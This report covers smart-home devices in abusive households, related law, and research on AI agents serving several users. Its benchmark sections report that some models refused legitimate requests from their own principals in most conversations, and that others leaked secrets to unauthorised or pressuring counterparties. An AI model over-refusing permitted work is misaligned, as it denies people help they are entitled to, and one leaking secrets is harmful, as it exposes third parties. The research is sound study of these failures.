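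In *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014), the CJEU held that the household exemption does not cover a fixed home camera that films a public space, even partially. The ruling did not make such cameras illegal. The court's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), explains that the law can still take account of an owner's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced the directive that the court applied, but it contains the same exemption. The lawyer Thomas Helbing reads the GDPR exemption just as narrowly in *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*.

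If the hypothetical household were in the EU, Alex would therefore need a lawful reason to film the neighbour across the street, and the neighbour would not have to show that the camera had harmed her. Bea's position is weaker because the living room camera films no public space, which would let Alex argue that recording her there is a household activity. An employer who films a nanny to supervise her work would probably find it harder to call this purely personal, but the Ryneš ruling did not concern domestic workers.

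The exemption covers only individuals, so a manufacturer cannot claim it. However, Ring describes itself as only a data processor and the camera's owner as the controller. A regulator does not have to accept that description. If a regulator accepted it and also treated indoor filming as a household activity, Alex would be exempt and Bea could enforce few duties against Ring.

### Can one resident consent for another?

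In Garner v. Amazon, a federal judge considered Amazon's claim that one resident can accept its terms for the whole household (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Some plaintiffs had registered an Alexa device themselves, and others lived with one that somebody else had registered. The second group sued under wiretap laws, which restrict recording private conversations without consent.

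The judge held that people do not accept a contract just by using a device that someone else bought under it, but that one resident can accept it as another's agent. Michael McNealy had bought a device with his wife, let her use his name for anything to do with electronic equipment, and asked her to set up particular functions. The judge held that she had accepted the terms for him too, and dismissed his claim. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up their device himself. She said she left technical matters to him, but this did not prove that she had authorised him to accept the terms for her. A passenger user who helps to choose a speaker may therefore have a weaker claim than one whom nobody consulted.

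The judge found that Tesoriero had consented to Amazon recording her requests to Alexa, because the device could not work otherwise. The judge treated recordings that began by mistake differently, because she had been talking to someone in her own home and was not trying to use any technology. Amazon's policies were online, but she had no obligation to read them.

Her claim covers only accidental recordings from before she sued in 2021. By then she knew that the device could record by mistake, and she continued to live with it and use it, so the judge held that she had consented to later recordings. This reasoning may be fair to someone who can unplug the speaker, but it would be harsh on Bea if she knew about the recordings and was afraid to touch Alex's device. Learning about the problem would weaken her claim without giving her any way to stop the recordings.

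The ruling let three people who had not registered their devices continue with claims over accidental recordings, under federal law and the laws of Washington, Florida and Maryland, but it did not find that Amazon had broken the law. A court may have to examine Tesoriero's recordings one by one to see which contain a private conversation. The judge had earlier found that these claims depended too much on individual circumstances for a class action. So although the plaintiffs cited evidence of one to three false activations per device per month, and hundreds of millions overall, most of the people recorded would have to sue individually.

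The people who had registered devices did worse. The judge dismissed their consumer protection claims, partly because Amazon had disclosed that false activations happen and partly because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading. In April they asked him to reinstate the claims (Riley, *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims*, 2026).

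Regulators can act without waiting for a resident to sue. In 2023, Amazon settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *Consumer Protection and Data Privacy Litigation*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Labaton, describes that case as arising from similar claims. The court in Garner then ordered Amazon to hand over potentially millions of related documents. Neither case concerned a partner playing back the recordings, which is what Bea would fear most.

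### Separating from an abuser's account

The US Congress's *Safe Connections Act of 2022* lets a survivor who shares a mobile plan with an abuser have either person's line removed from it. The California Legislature then passed *Senate Bill No. 1394* (2024), on remote access to cars, and *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025), on other connected devices. The request process for cars began in July 2025. The device law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*.

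| | Phone lines (US) | Cars (California) | Other connected devices (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | An adult survivor, or an adult who cares for one | Anyone with legal possession of the car | A survivor, someone who cares for one, or a survivor's representative |
| Proof of abuse | A signed statement from a professional such as a doctor, social worker or advocate, or an official record such as a police report | None | Much the same as for phone lines |
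| Other proof | A statement that the survivor uses the line | The vehicle's identification number, and its title or a court order | Documents showing exclusive possession or control of the device |
| Company's deadline | Two business days | Two business days | Two business days |
| Notice to the other person | Allowed, but the company must tell the survivor the date first | Not expressly forbidden | Forbidden |

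None of the three laws requires a conviction or lets the account holder veto the request, and companies cannot charge for the change. These rules remove some obstacles that survivors described in interviews, such as Amazon's refusal to unlink a doorbell without a former partner's password.

While California was considering the car law, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2024) worried that the deadline of two business days was too long for a survivor who needed the car to escape. A request made on a Friday evening might not take effect until Tuesday.

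A change in access can also alert the abuser. AT&T's *Understanding the Safe Connections Act* (2024) says that carriers will not contact the account holder before separating a line, but the account holder gets an alert when it happens. A survivor who knows the date can plan around it, for instance by leaving first. California's device law forbids the company from telling the abuser, but he may still find out when a doorbell disappears from his app.

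### Why the device law may not help Bea

The California Assembly Judiciary Committee noted in *Connected Devices* (2025) that survivors often lack the power to restrict an abuser's access to shared devices. The law nevertheless requires a survivor to prove exclusive possession or control of the device. Bea almost certainly can't do this while she lives with Alex. If Alex moves out, she may still need a divorce decree or a court order first, even though the speaker is in her kitchen.

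Instead of removing anyone, a company can also comply by telling the survivor how to reset the device to its factory settings, as long as anyone next to the device can do this without a password. Bea could then take over the speaker without Alex's help, but she might lose evidence. Alex could also reset it the same way during a visit.

The law does not cover devices that are more than ten years old or that the company no longer supports. This may matter for locks and thermostats, because people keep them for a long time. The law covers several crimes besides domestic violence, including human trafficking and sexual offences, but it does not help a cleaner who merely objects to a camera.

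Companies that ignore a valid request risk a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each device, and both the injured person and public prosecutors can sue. An abuser who keeps using a device after losing access faces the same penalty. The phone law is more lenient on companies, excusing carriers that lack the technical means to separate a line and protecting carriers from lawsuits over how they comply. Enforcement therefore depends on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

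### A switch inside the car

California's car law originally went further than the other two by requiring manufacturers to change the product itself. A driver would be able to turn off location tracking from inside the car without a password or an app. The account holder would get no notification, and only someone in the car could turn tracking back on. This would help a driver who had no paperwork and could not wait two days.

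The requirement was due to apply from 1 July 2026 to existing cars that could receive the necessary software update. Carmakers said this was impossible. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued in *Automakers Warn Vehicle Sales in California at Risk Without Immediate Action* (2026) that companies start developing a model seven to eight years before it reaches the road, and that the switch must not interfere with emergency services or theft prevention. It warned that sales in California might have to stop.

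A day before the deadline, California's governor signed an amendment, Senate Bill 719 (Governor of California, 2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 719* (2026), gives manufacturers until July 2027 to add the switch to cars of model year 2027 or older. Cars of model years 2028 to 2030 must get it as soon as practicable after sale. Both groups are exempt where the change is technologically infeasible, but this exemption does not apply from model year 2031 onward. A CalMatters columnist concluded in *Tech devices in California’s new cars create thorny political issues* (2026) that nobody could say when, if ever, cars would have the switch. That seems too pessimistic about new cars, but it may well prove right for some older ones.

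The amendment weakened the law in two other ways. The 2024 version required cars from 2028 to show when someone outside the car had accessed its location or controls. The new version requires only a sign that location access is enabled, starting with model year 2031, so a driver would learn that her partner could be tracking her but not whether he was. The law now also covers only vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg) or less, which excludes many large pickups and SUVs. This limit applies to the request process too, although the trade association pointed out that the amendment leaves that process and its deadline unchanged. The separate device law exempts companies that the car law covers, so someone whose partner tracks her in a heavy pickup may be unable to use either law.

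### How much proof should a company want?

Stricter proof requirements exclude genuine victims, but loosening them makes it easier for an abuser to pose as a victim. The car law is the easiest to use because it doesn't require proof of abuse, which also lets an abuser whose name is on the title use it to remove the victim's access. A court order giving one partner the car overrides a joint title, but someone has to go to court to get it.

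The device law guards against this by requiring proof of both abuse and possession, and a false sworn statement could lead to a perjury charge. It offers less protection against an abuser who goes to the police first, because a report of his allegation also counts as evidence of abuse. He would still have to show that he alone controlled the device, which might be easy if he had forced his partner out.

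A phone subsidy linked to the Safe Connections Act provides some evidence of how paperwork affects survivors. It offers poorer survivors up to $9.25 a month for up to six months, but they must show that they have asked for a line separation. The FCC's *Evaluating The Effectiveness of Emergency Lifeline Support For Survivors Report* (2025) counted 5,429 applications in about 15 months. Of these, 2,469 qualified for the ordinary low-income subsidy. Only 17 of the other 2,960 qualified as survivors, mostly because applicants had not documented a separation request, and two enrolled.

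These figures do not show how many people separated their lines, and some applicants may never have shared a plan with the abuser. The FCC attributed the low enrolment partly to low public awareness. It surveyed organisations that work with survivors or provide phone service, but only about 3.4% of those contacted responded. Sixteen respondents said survivors could separate a line without much difficulty, 8 said they could not and 53 did not know. The FCC thought significant fraud was unlikely, but we can't infer much from two enrolments about how often people would lie to get help.

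### Protection orders

A protection order is a civil court order that can forbid someone to contact, follow or harass another person. It can address a whole pattern of behaviour, which helps when each incident is hard to prove. In Washington State, the person asking for one must show that the abuse more likely than not happened, a standard known as a preponderance of the evidence, according to the law firm Blair & Kim. The firm's article *Coercive Control and Protection Orders in Washington* explains that a pattern of coercive control can be enough without a recent assault. It discusses an appeal in which the court upheld orders based largely on such control.

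In November 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld a five-year order in a case involving an Alexa device. The decision is unpublished, so it carries little weight as precedent. Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026) reports that the man had strangled his wife in 2020 and pleaded guilty to assault. After a criminal court banned him from contacting her, he allegedly used Alexa's Drop In feature to connect to a device in her home. He also allegedly tracked her card purchases, changed her email password, followed her car and hid in bushes to watch her.

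The judgment does not establish what he heard through the device or how he still had access to it. The court still upheld the order, with the device incident as one part of a much larger body of evidence. In the criminal cases, however, prosecutors dropped three charges of violating the no-contact order as part of a plea agreement, and Seattle dismissed a stalking charge without giving an official reason. This woman could show the court evidence of his physical violence and years of stalking. Someone whose only complaint was an unexplained connection to a speaker would have a much weaker case.

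Courts can disagree about the same devices. Fox Rothschild's *Air Tags and Listening Devices Can Be Domestic Violence Too* (2026) describes a New Jersey case in which a mother hid an AirTag and a listening device in her two-year-old's bag. The trial court refused the father a final restraining order. In February 2026 an appeal court found that such conduct could be domestic violence, but the decision is not binding precedent.

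California's family law now expressly covers disturbing a partner's peace through connected devices, and it counts coercive control as a form of disturbance. A judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the other side. If Bea lived in California and such an order gave her exclusive use of the speaker, it could serve as both kinds of proof the device law requires. But Alex would normally receive a copy of the order, so Bea would need to be somewhere safe by then.

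### Criminal charges

In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship is itself a crime, so prosecutors can rely on a pattern of acts, such as fifty thermostat changes in a month, rather than a single one. But they must meet a higher standard of proof than a person seeking a protection order, and the device may hold no evidence.

Other evidence can make up for this. A prosecution can succeed when a device is part of the abuse, as it did against the Sydney man who misused his former partner's Tesla app. But prosecution usually comes after months of harm, and a conviction does not remove the abuser from an account. The victim may still have to ask the manufacturer to do that, using the court's papers as proof.

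## Do AI assistants keep the design of one user and one account?

An AI assistant, like a smart lock, usually starts work when one person signs in to an account. Developers organise the assistant's memory, permissions and goals around that person, a design called the single-user assumption. They also build this assumption into the language model, the program that writes the assistant's replies, before anyone signs in.

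### One role, one score and one memory

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the assumption of one user to the way developers format messages and train models. A chat program sends the model a transcript in which every message has a role, usually "system" for standing instructions, "user" for what a person types or "assistant" for the model's replies. None of the interfaces they tested had separate roles for different people. If Alex and Bea, from the hypothetical household, both talk to an assistant in the kitchen, the software can put their names in front of their words, but both still appear in one user's message. The model has to work out from the text who wants what and who is allowed to have it.

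Training reinforces this. Developers first train a model to imitate one good reply to each prompt. They then show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second model to give every reply a single score. The usual method fits the scores so that the gap between two replies' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. If 60% prefer reply A to reply B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. The gap reflects the share of people who preferred A, but not who they were. An assistant trained to earn high scores will therefore lean towards A even when talking to someone who would have chosen B.

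Developers can correct for this with memory features, which tell the model about the person it is serving. These features usually belong to one person too. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on a user's past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. An inbox also contains messages written by other people. Permissions tend to follow the same account, because an assistant can read mail or spend money only after somebody has connected a mailbox or a card.

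### How other people become involved

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how assistants built around one person come to affect others. They searched five databases for work published from January 2022 to September 2026, found 3,470 unique records, and kept 237 after screening titles and abstracts. Eligible studies had to concern a language-model assistant normally organised around one person, show somebody else becoming involved, and give evidence or reasoning for a resulting risk. Forty-eight studies qualified, and searches of Google Scholar and citations added ten. Of these 58 studies, 38 were published in 2026.

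The reviewers identified five pathways by which other people become involved. The most familiar is shared use, such as when relatives who like different temperatures control the heating through the same assistant. In cross-user interaction, one person's assistant deals with other people or their assistants, for example by negotiating a price or asking colleagues for information. Shared infrastructure can connect people who have never heard of each other. In one case, two people ran the same app in separate sessions, but the app kept their data in a common temporary store that did not distinguish between users.

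The remaining pathways involve non-users, people who do not operate an assistant but are affected by what it senses, stores, says or does. Sometimes their information is in the user's files. An assistant that can read Alex's messages, email and calendar might combine scattered details to infer something about Bea that she never told anyone. A microphone or camera can also pick up non-users, as when an AI note-taker records everyone in a meeting.

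Chen and colleagues recorded 123 roles for these additional people and classed 100 of them as direct involvement. Of those 100 roles, 41 were for people who received messages from someone else's assistant or otherwise dealt with it. Such a person may have no more say over the assistant than a cleaner has over an employer's camera, so the split between direct and indirect involvement is a poor guide to who has control.

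### What goes wrong, and what researchers have tried

The reviewers found 118 "risk instances" in the studies and sorted them into five domains. In each instance, they could trace a risk from an assistant's single-user design to its effect on someone.

| Risk domain | Instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about who is speaking or whose turn it is | 20 | A voice assistant treats a bystander's remark as part of its user's request |
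| Information reaching the wrong person | 52 | A shared voice assistant reveals one person's secret when another asks a question |
| Poor coordination of a group task | 17 | A travel plan for several people leaves out what one of them wanted |
| Confusion over who may give instructions or use resources | 21 | An agent accepts superficial signs that a stranger is its owner |
| Disturbance to relationships or surroundings | 8 | Someone's private prompts about a disagreement become material for a confrontation |

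In research on people who share a chatbot account, participants expected others to look at their history, so they left out sensitive details, deleted conversations or moved to private accounts. Some also used the history to check whether others were following the account's rules. Families had a similar problem when parents could read their children's prompts.

The counts reflect what researchers have studied, so they do not measure how often things go wrong. The reviewers would have excluded a study that found an assistant working well for a whole family, and they did not assess the benefits of sharing. Of the 118 instances, 94 used evidence from the original study itself, but that includes laboratory benchmarks as well as interviews with users. Only six instances came from households and families, compared with 31 from companies and other organisations.

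Somebody had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118. For another 70, researchers had only suggested one, and for 16 the reviewers found nothing. The responses fall into five groups:

- To keep track of who is speaking, some systems recognise voices and give each person a separate profile and memory.
- To protect information, others filter out bystanders' speech, separate private memory from shared memory, or check who will receive a fact before disclosing it.
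- To coordinate groups, one tested system notices when information is missing and asks another person's assistant for it.
- To control what agents do for people, researchers have tied permissions to particular users, required extra approval for serious actions and kept records of who asked for what.
- To give affected people notice and control, one system for shared virtual reality crops camera images before uploading them and asks the user to confirm.

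In the last example, the user gives the confirmation but may not be the person in the picture. Most ideas for giving bystanders their own choice, such as asking for consent in real time or letting them opt out, were still proposals.

Chen and colleagues found no method that reliably turned several people's wishes into a plan that was both workable and fair. No one had shown that permission checks hold from the first request to the final action, and in one test an invalid approval still led to a booking. Nobody had tested whether voice recognition could protect one person's secrets from someone with a similar voice, which matters in a home because relatives often sound alike.

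Better recognition also has a drawback, because an assistant that reliably distinguishes Bea from Alex must keep more data about both of them. Bea might welcome this if it gave her a private memory, but not if Alex could open that memory.

### A formula for several users

A principal is a person whose instructions and aims an assistant should act on. Yang and colleagues describe what an assistant with several principals would have to do:

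$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big[\, w_1 U_1(a; C_1, p_1) + \dots + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N) \,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi)$$

The assistant chooses an action $a$, such as a reply or a change to the heating, from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible actions. There are $N$ users, and $i$ stands for any one of them. The utility $U_i$ measures how good the action is for user $i$, given that user's private information $C_i$ and level of authority $p_i$. The weight $w_i \ge 0$ sets how much that user's utility counts. The assistant multiplies each utility by its weight, adds the results and looks for the action with the highest total.

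The second half of the formula limits the choice to a set of permitted actions, $\mathcal{F}$, which depends on the shared information $C^{\text{share}}$ and a policy $\Pi$. The policy contains two kinds of rule. Precedence rules forbid the assistant from satisfying one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. Access rules forbid it from revealing private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

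Suppose an assistant controls the thermostat in Alex and Bea's flat while a friend is staying in the cold spare room. The numbers below are invented utilities for three temperatures.

| Temperature | Alex | Bea | Overnight guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 22 °C | 2 | 10 | 10 |

If Alex and Bea both have a weight of 1, the totals for 18, 20 and 22 °C are 11, 14 and 12, so the assistant chooses 20 °C. If Alex's weight is 3, the totals are 31, 28 and 16, and it chooses 18 °C. If Bea's weight is 3 instead, 22 °C has the highest total, but a precedence rule in Alex's favour would still forbid it when Alex has asked for 18 °C and Bea for 22 °C.

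The guest is not a user, so the guest's column is not in the sum. Counting all three people equally would give totals of 11, 17 and 22, and the assistant would choose 22 °C. The formula gives non-users no weight of their own, but they can still benefit if the policy protects them or if a user cares about them, as a considerate host would.

The calculation is easy once someone has chosen the weights and rules, but people in many homes would disagree about what those should be. Yang and colleagues fix both in advance, test only whether models follow them, and leave the weighing of competing preferences to later research. They also warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce power inequalities, and they suggest basing authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent. Ownership would put Alex first again, because Alex bought the devices, so the other people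 in the home would depend heavily on the rules about consent.

### How 26 models handled three office tasks

The tests are set in fictional workplaces. In the first test, several people give the model instructions at once, and some of these conflict. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. The model must accept the right requests and then carry them out. Its selection score is twice the number of requests it correctly accepted, divided by the sum of the number it accepted and the number it should have accepted. If it should accept four requests and accepts five, three of them correctly, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 4), or 67 out of 100.

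The second test puts the model in charge of confidential information, such as a salary database. It must answer a director entitled to see the data and refuse an engineer who is not, even if someone pressures it or falsely claims to have permission. In the third test, the model schedules a meeting for people with different calendars, some of whom mention their constraints only when asked. Another language model played the people in the second and third tests.

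| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Serving authorised people | Arranging meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
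| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |
| Range of all 26 | 14.8–97.3 | 29.8–93.4 | 77.3–100.0 | 54.9–97.5 | 22.9–80.1 | 41.8–90.5 |

The best models were good at recognising whose instructions took priority, but most still did worse when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, carried out compatible instructions with 94.2% accuracy and conflicting ones with 86.8%.

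Scores for secrecy mean little on their own, because a model can protect every secret by refusing everyone. GPT-5.2 never disclosed anything to the wrong person, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Of the 26 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 served authorised people best and protected secrets worst. Some models also protected secrets less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 at the start to 91.1 by the tenth round. A one-round test could therefore be quite misleading about an assistant in a home, where people talk to the same one for years.

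Yang and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with four models to test whether the number of people was the problem. It largely was for scheduling meetings, where success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser answered for everyone from the same calendars. The results for protecting secrets were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when only an unauthorised person was in the conversation, while the other three models did worse. GPT-5.2 gave away protected information in 32% of these conversations, compared with none when legitimate users were also present. It was also much more helpful to authorised people when nobody else was there. Having several people in the conversation seems to have made it more cautious with all of them.

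The scores depend partly on the simulated people. When a weaker model played the participants, success at arranging meetings usually fell, by as much as 28 points. The tests also gave the models a clear ranking or a list of who may see what, which few families have. Even then, one of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, relied partly on job titles, and its score fell about 7 points when the instructions gave the most authority to someone with a junior title. A home assistant would have to use other clues. Yang and colleagues suggest that models without a clear rule may favour whoever words a request most assertively, which would be a bad way to settle a dispute between a controlling partner and a frightened one.

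### When the other person is an opponent

A personal agent often talks to people it does not serve. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study an agent that acts for one principal while it talks separately to a "counterparty", an outsider whose interests may conflict with the principal's. Li works for Pine AI, whose agent negotiates bills and handles complaints by phone, so the problem matters to him commercially.

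In one of their examples, the seller of a used car asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and has told her agent to keep the lower figure secret. The agent can fail her by revealing the figure, by giving in to an ultimatum, by hinting that she is eager to sell, or by putting the secret in an advertisement. In other scenarios, it can fail by exposing a third person's confidential information, such as the names of witnesses to an incident. The sixth type of failure is refusing the principal's own reasonable requests, such as a request to summarise her notes. Li and Shi included it so that an agent could not succeed by refusing everything.

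The main comparison tested 13 models on 36 scenarios, with five runs of each. The researchers gave the agents either no instructions about loyalty, a set of seven loyalty rules, or the rules plus a label showing whether the agent was talking to its principal or an outsider. Language models played the outsiders and judged the results.

Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of conversations on average. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The last three failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of conversations, and they leaked secrets in 3%. The nine models with lower failure rates refused legitimate requests in 14% of conversations and leaked secrets in 12%. On new scenarios, their leak rate rose to 18%.

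The loyalty rules helped some models but not the ones that refused too much. In one run, GPT-5-mini's failures rose from 44% without the rules to 76% with them. One rule tells the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger and their credentials and urgency as negotiating tactics. Agents that followed the rules sometimes mistook their own principal for that stranger, which led to nine wrongful refusals in a separate set of 12 conversations. There were only three when a label identified the person the agent was talking to, which a single "user" role does not do.

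Li and Shi also tried retraining smaller models. Every method they tested either left some leaks or produced more refusals, and they conclude that the trade-off is structural. That conclusion seems too strong, since most of their evidence comes from small models and a few dozen scenarios. In the office tests, GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both protecting secrets and serving authorised people. Those tests involved different situations and less bargaining, but they suggest that a better model can improve on both at once. The real failure rates could still be higher than the measured ones, because a human opponent may be more persuasive than a simulated one.

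Bea's position is very different in the two papers. If she is a user of a shared assistant, her wishes have a weight and the assistant has to balance them against Alex's. If she messages Alex's personal agent about the heating, she is the counterparty. Apart from the scenarios about third parties' secrets, the loyalty test measures only how well the agent serves its principal. This is reasonable for a car sale, where both sides expect to bargain. It is much less suitable for two people who live together, particularly if one is afraid of the other.

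### Home assistants that recognise voices

Amazon and Google have kept household accounts but try to recognise the people who share them. Alexa+ does not support switching between accounts, according to Amazon. A family can either register every device to one account or upgrade each adult's account.

Voice ID lets Alexa recognise who is speaking. Amazon gives the example of playing music that suits the speaker's taste instead of the household's combined listening. Visual ID recognises people by face on devices with a camera. Both depend on stored data about the person's body, which Amazon deletes if the system has not recognised that person for 18 months. If the account holder chooses not to save any voice recordings, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on the account and the feature stops working. Alex, not Bea, would therefore choose between having Bea's requests recorded in Alex's account and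 losing the feature that tells their voices apart.

Recognition can also fail. When Alexa does not recognise a child's voice on an ordinary device, the parental controls do not apply.

Alexa also collects information that nobody deliberately gives it. If someone turns the thermostat by hand, Alexa may receive the new setting. An account holder can view the last 30 days of device history, which Amazon describes as a way to understand how household members use their devices. The Hunches feature, on by default, can take some actions without a request, such as switching off the lights "when you're away". This works well for people who live alone, but in a shared home the system must also detect whether anyone else is in.

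Alexa+ collects information about people outside the home through the customer's emails and documents. If a customer links an email account, Amazon stores contacts and upcoming events from the messages. If a customer shares a document with Alexa and later deletes it, Amazon may still keep a summary or text extracted from it. A friend whose letter Alex uploaded would have no obvious way to know that Amazon had kept any of it.

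Google does more to separate people's histories. According to Google, it saves household members' requests to the voice assistant in their own accounts if they enrol in Voice Match. Bea could therefore have a history that does not appear in Alex's account. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* adds that the assistant can tell each person about their own calendar and commute.

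Guests get less protection. If the device does not recognise a voice, Google may store that person's requests in the owner's account, where the owner can read them but not play the audio. Google asks owners to make sure guests understand this, but in the surveys described earlier, most hosts would not volunteer such information. Guest Mode prevents this storage, but only if someone knows to turn it on. The device may also mistake someone else's voice for the owner's and give that person the owner's information.

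Some settings for Gemini for Home, Google's newer assistant, cover everybody at once. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* explains that the person who manages the home can leave answers unfiltered, filter them for guests or filter them for everyone. Gadget Hacks reports that once somebody enables Continued Conversation, which keeps the microphone open for a follow-up question, it also applies to guests, and nobody else has to opt in. Google says the feature can recognise remarks to other people in the room, but its announcement gave no accuracy figures.

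### Personal agents with one owner each

Newer personal agents are designed even more strictly around a single user. Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, can browse the web, fill out forms, send email and buy things. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each person's agent runs on a separate virtual computer, which also stores their data and passwords. A second agent, called Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet. Muse requests its owner's approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and the owner can see a record of what it has done, disconnect apps and tell it to forget things.

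This design protects the owner well. Nobody else's agent can reach the virtual computer, which should prevent the kind of leak that occurred when two people's sessions shared a temporary store. But the design does not keep out other people's information. In one of Meta's examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. Most friends would be pleased, but a dietary restriction can reveal an illness or a religion, and only the host has the controls Meta describes. Meta also promises that Muse can negotiate and sell a car for a higher price, which puts the buyer in the position of Li and Shi's counterparty.

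OpenAI calls its personal agents Dots. Its help centre explains what "your dot" can access and when it needs "your approval". This wording suggests that each agent has one owner whose consent counts, but it is weak evidence of how a dot treats the people it writes to or reads about.

Meta plans a version of Muse for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual computer with a key only the owner holds, so that even Meta cannot read it. This would give the owner much more privacy, but a friend who wanted to know what Muse had stored about them would have to ask the owner, because Meta could no longer check.

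## How far do household devices serve as precedents for AI agents?

Muse and Dots each serve one owner, much as Alex's doorbell does, so anyone who has studied shared devices might expect these agents to cause similar problems. An AI agent is an assistant that can carry out tasks, such as sending an email or unlocking a door, as well as answer questions. The argument from household devices has two premises and a conclusion:

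1. Devices built for one account holder harmed other people, even when the devices worked as designed.
2. An AI agent answers to one principal and affects many other people.
3. So an agent that obeys its principal perfectly can still do harm.

### Do the steps hold?

Advocates and victim-survivors have described partners who watched them through a shared camera or changed the heating, using devices that worked as their makers intended. The devices played a part in the harm, but this doesn't show that their single-account design caused it. A man who monitors his wife through a doorbell would probably find another way if they had no doorbell, and nobody has measured how much abuse would have happened anyway. Still, the account lets him watch from another city and gives her no way to remove him. Other harms had little to do with single-account design. Some former partners kept their access because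 attempts to revoke it failed, and a hidden tracker would be just as dangerous if two people shared its account.

Most personal agents answer to one person. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a dot is always on, has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. The user gives it goals and defines what it may do without asking. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes the beginning of a shift at work from "single-player" use of AI to teams in which several people work with agents. But an employer can decide who may instruct a shared agent, and an employee who objects can go to a manager. Couples have no equivalent authority, so the change at work is weak evidence that people will share agents at home.

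The company that trains an agent also sets rules that take priority over its owner's wishes. A lock maker decides what a lock can do too, but it can't make the lock treat a spiteful request differently from a kind one.

The conclusion is only that an obedient agent *can* do harm, and one example is enough to establish that. If Alex is controlling and asks the agent what time Bea came home, a correct answer may be enough to harm Bea. We don't need the history of doorbells to see this, but that history adds evidence that the problem arises in ordinary products, that manufacturers often overlook it, and that they are slow to fix it once millions of people have bought the product. We can't infer from it how often agents will cause such harm or how obedient they will be, and developers are not aiming for perfect obedience.

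### One agent in place of four apps

Suppose Alex replaces the household's apps with one agent on Alex's account. It has a memory, views the camera feeds, operates the lock and reads Alex's email. Bea can talk to it in the kitchen, but she can't log in to the account.

The biggest change is to abuse through intended use. With separate apps, Alex would have to read the lock's history, sit through the video and piece together Bea's day, which is tedious enough to give her some protection. An agent can summarise her day in seconds, every day, whether Alex is considerate or controlling. It can also draw on Alex's email, which none of the separate apps could read.

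AI agents make covert spying harder to recognise. Bea knows where all the cameras are, but she may not know that an agent now analyses the footage, or what it has inferred about her. Under the decision tree, this would still count as intended use because she knows about the devices, although for her it is much closer to secret surveillance. Searching the house would not reveal the change, so an advocate would have to ask what Bea knows about the software as well as the devices.

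Repurposing is barely a useful category for general-purpose agents, because an agent could do without almost any single thing it does, so nearly every misuse would count as repurposing. A developer also can't simply remove the risky feature, because an agent that couldn't answer questions about other people would be of little use as an agent. The developer can only try to train it to handle some of those questions more carefully.

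An AI agent could make a former partner's unauthorized access easier or harder to end. If Alex moves out, Bea has one account to deal with instead of four, and the company could end Alex's access to the whole home in one step by closing or transferring it. If the company refuses, Alex keeps all of that access. Cutting the agent off from the cameras would not erase its memory of what it had seen. Alex would also still remember things after being removed from a lock, but the agent's memory may be far more detailed, and Alex can search it.

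### What an agent can do that a lock cannot

A smart lock carries out any valid command. An agent can consider what the command is for, ask a question, do part of what its owner wants, or refuse. It could also tell Bea about the command. A well-designed agent might protect her better than the apps did, but only if it recognises that something is wrong.

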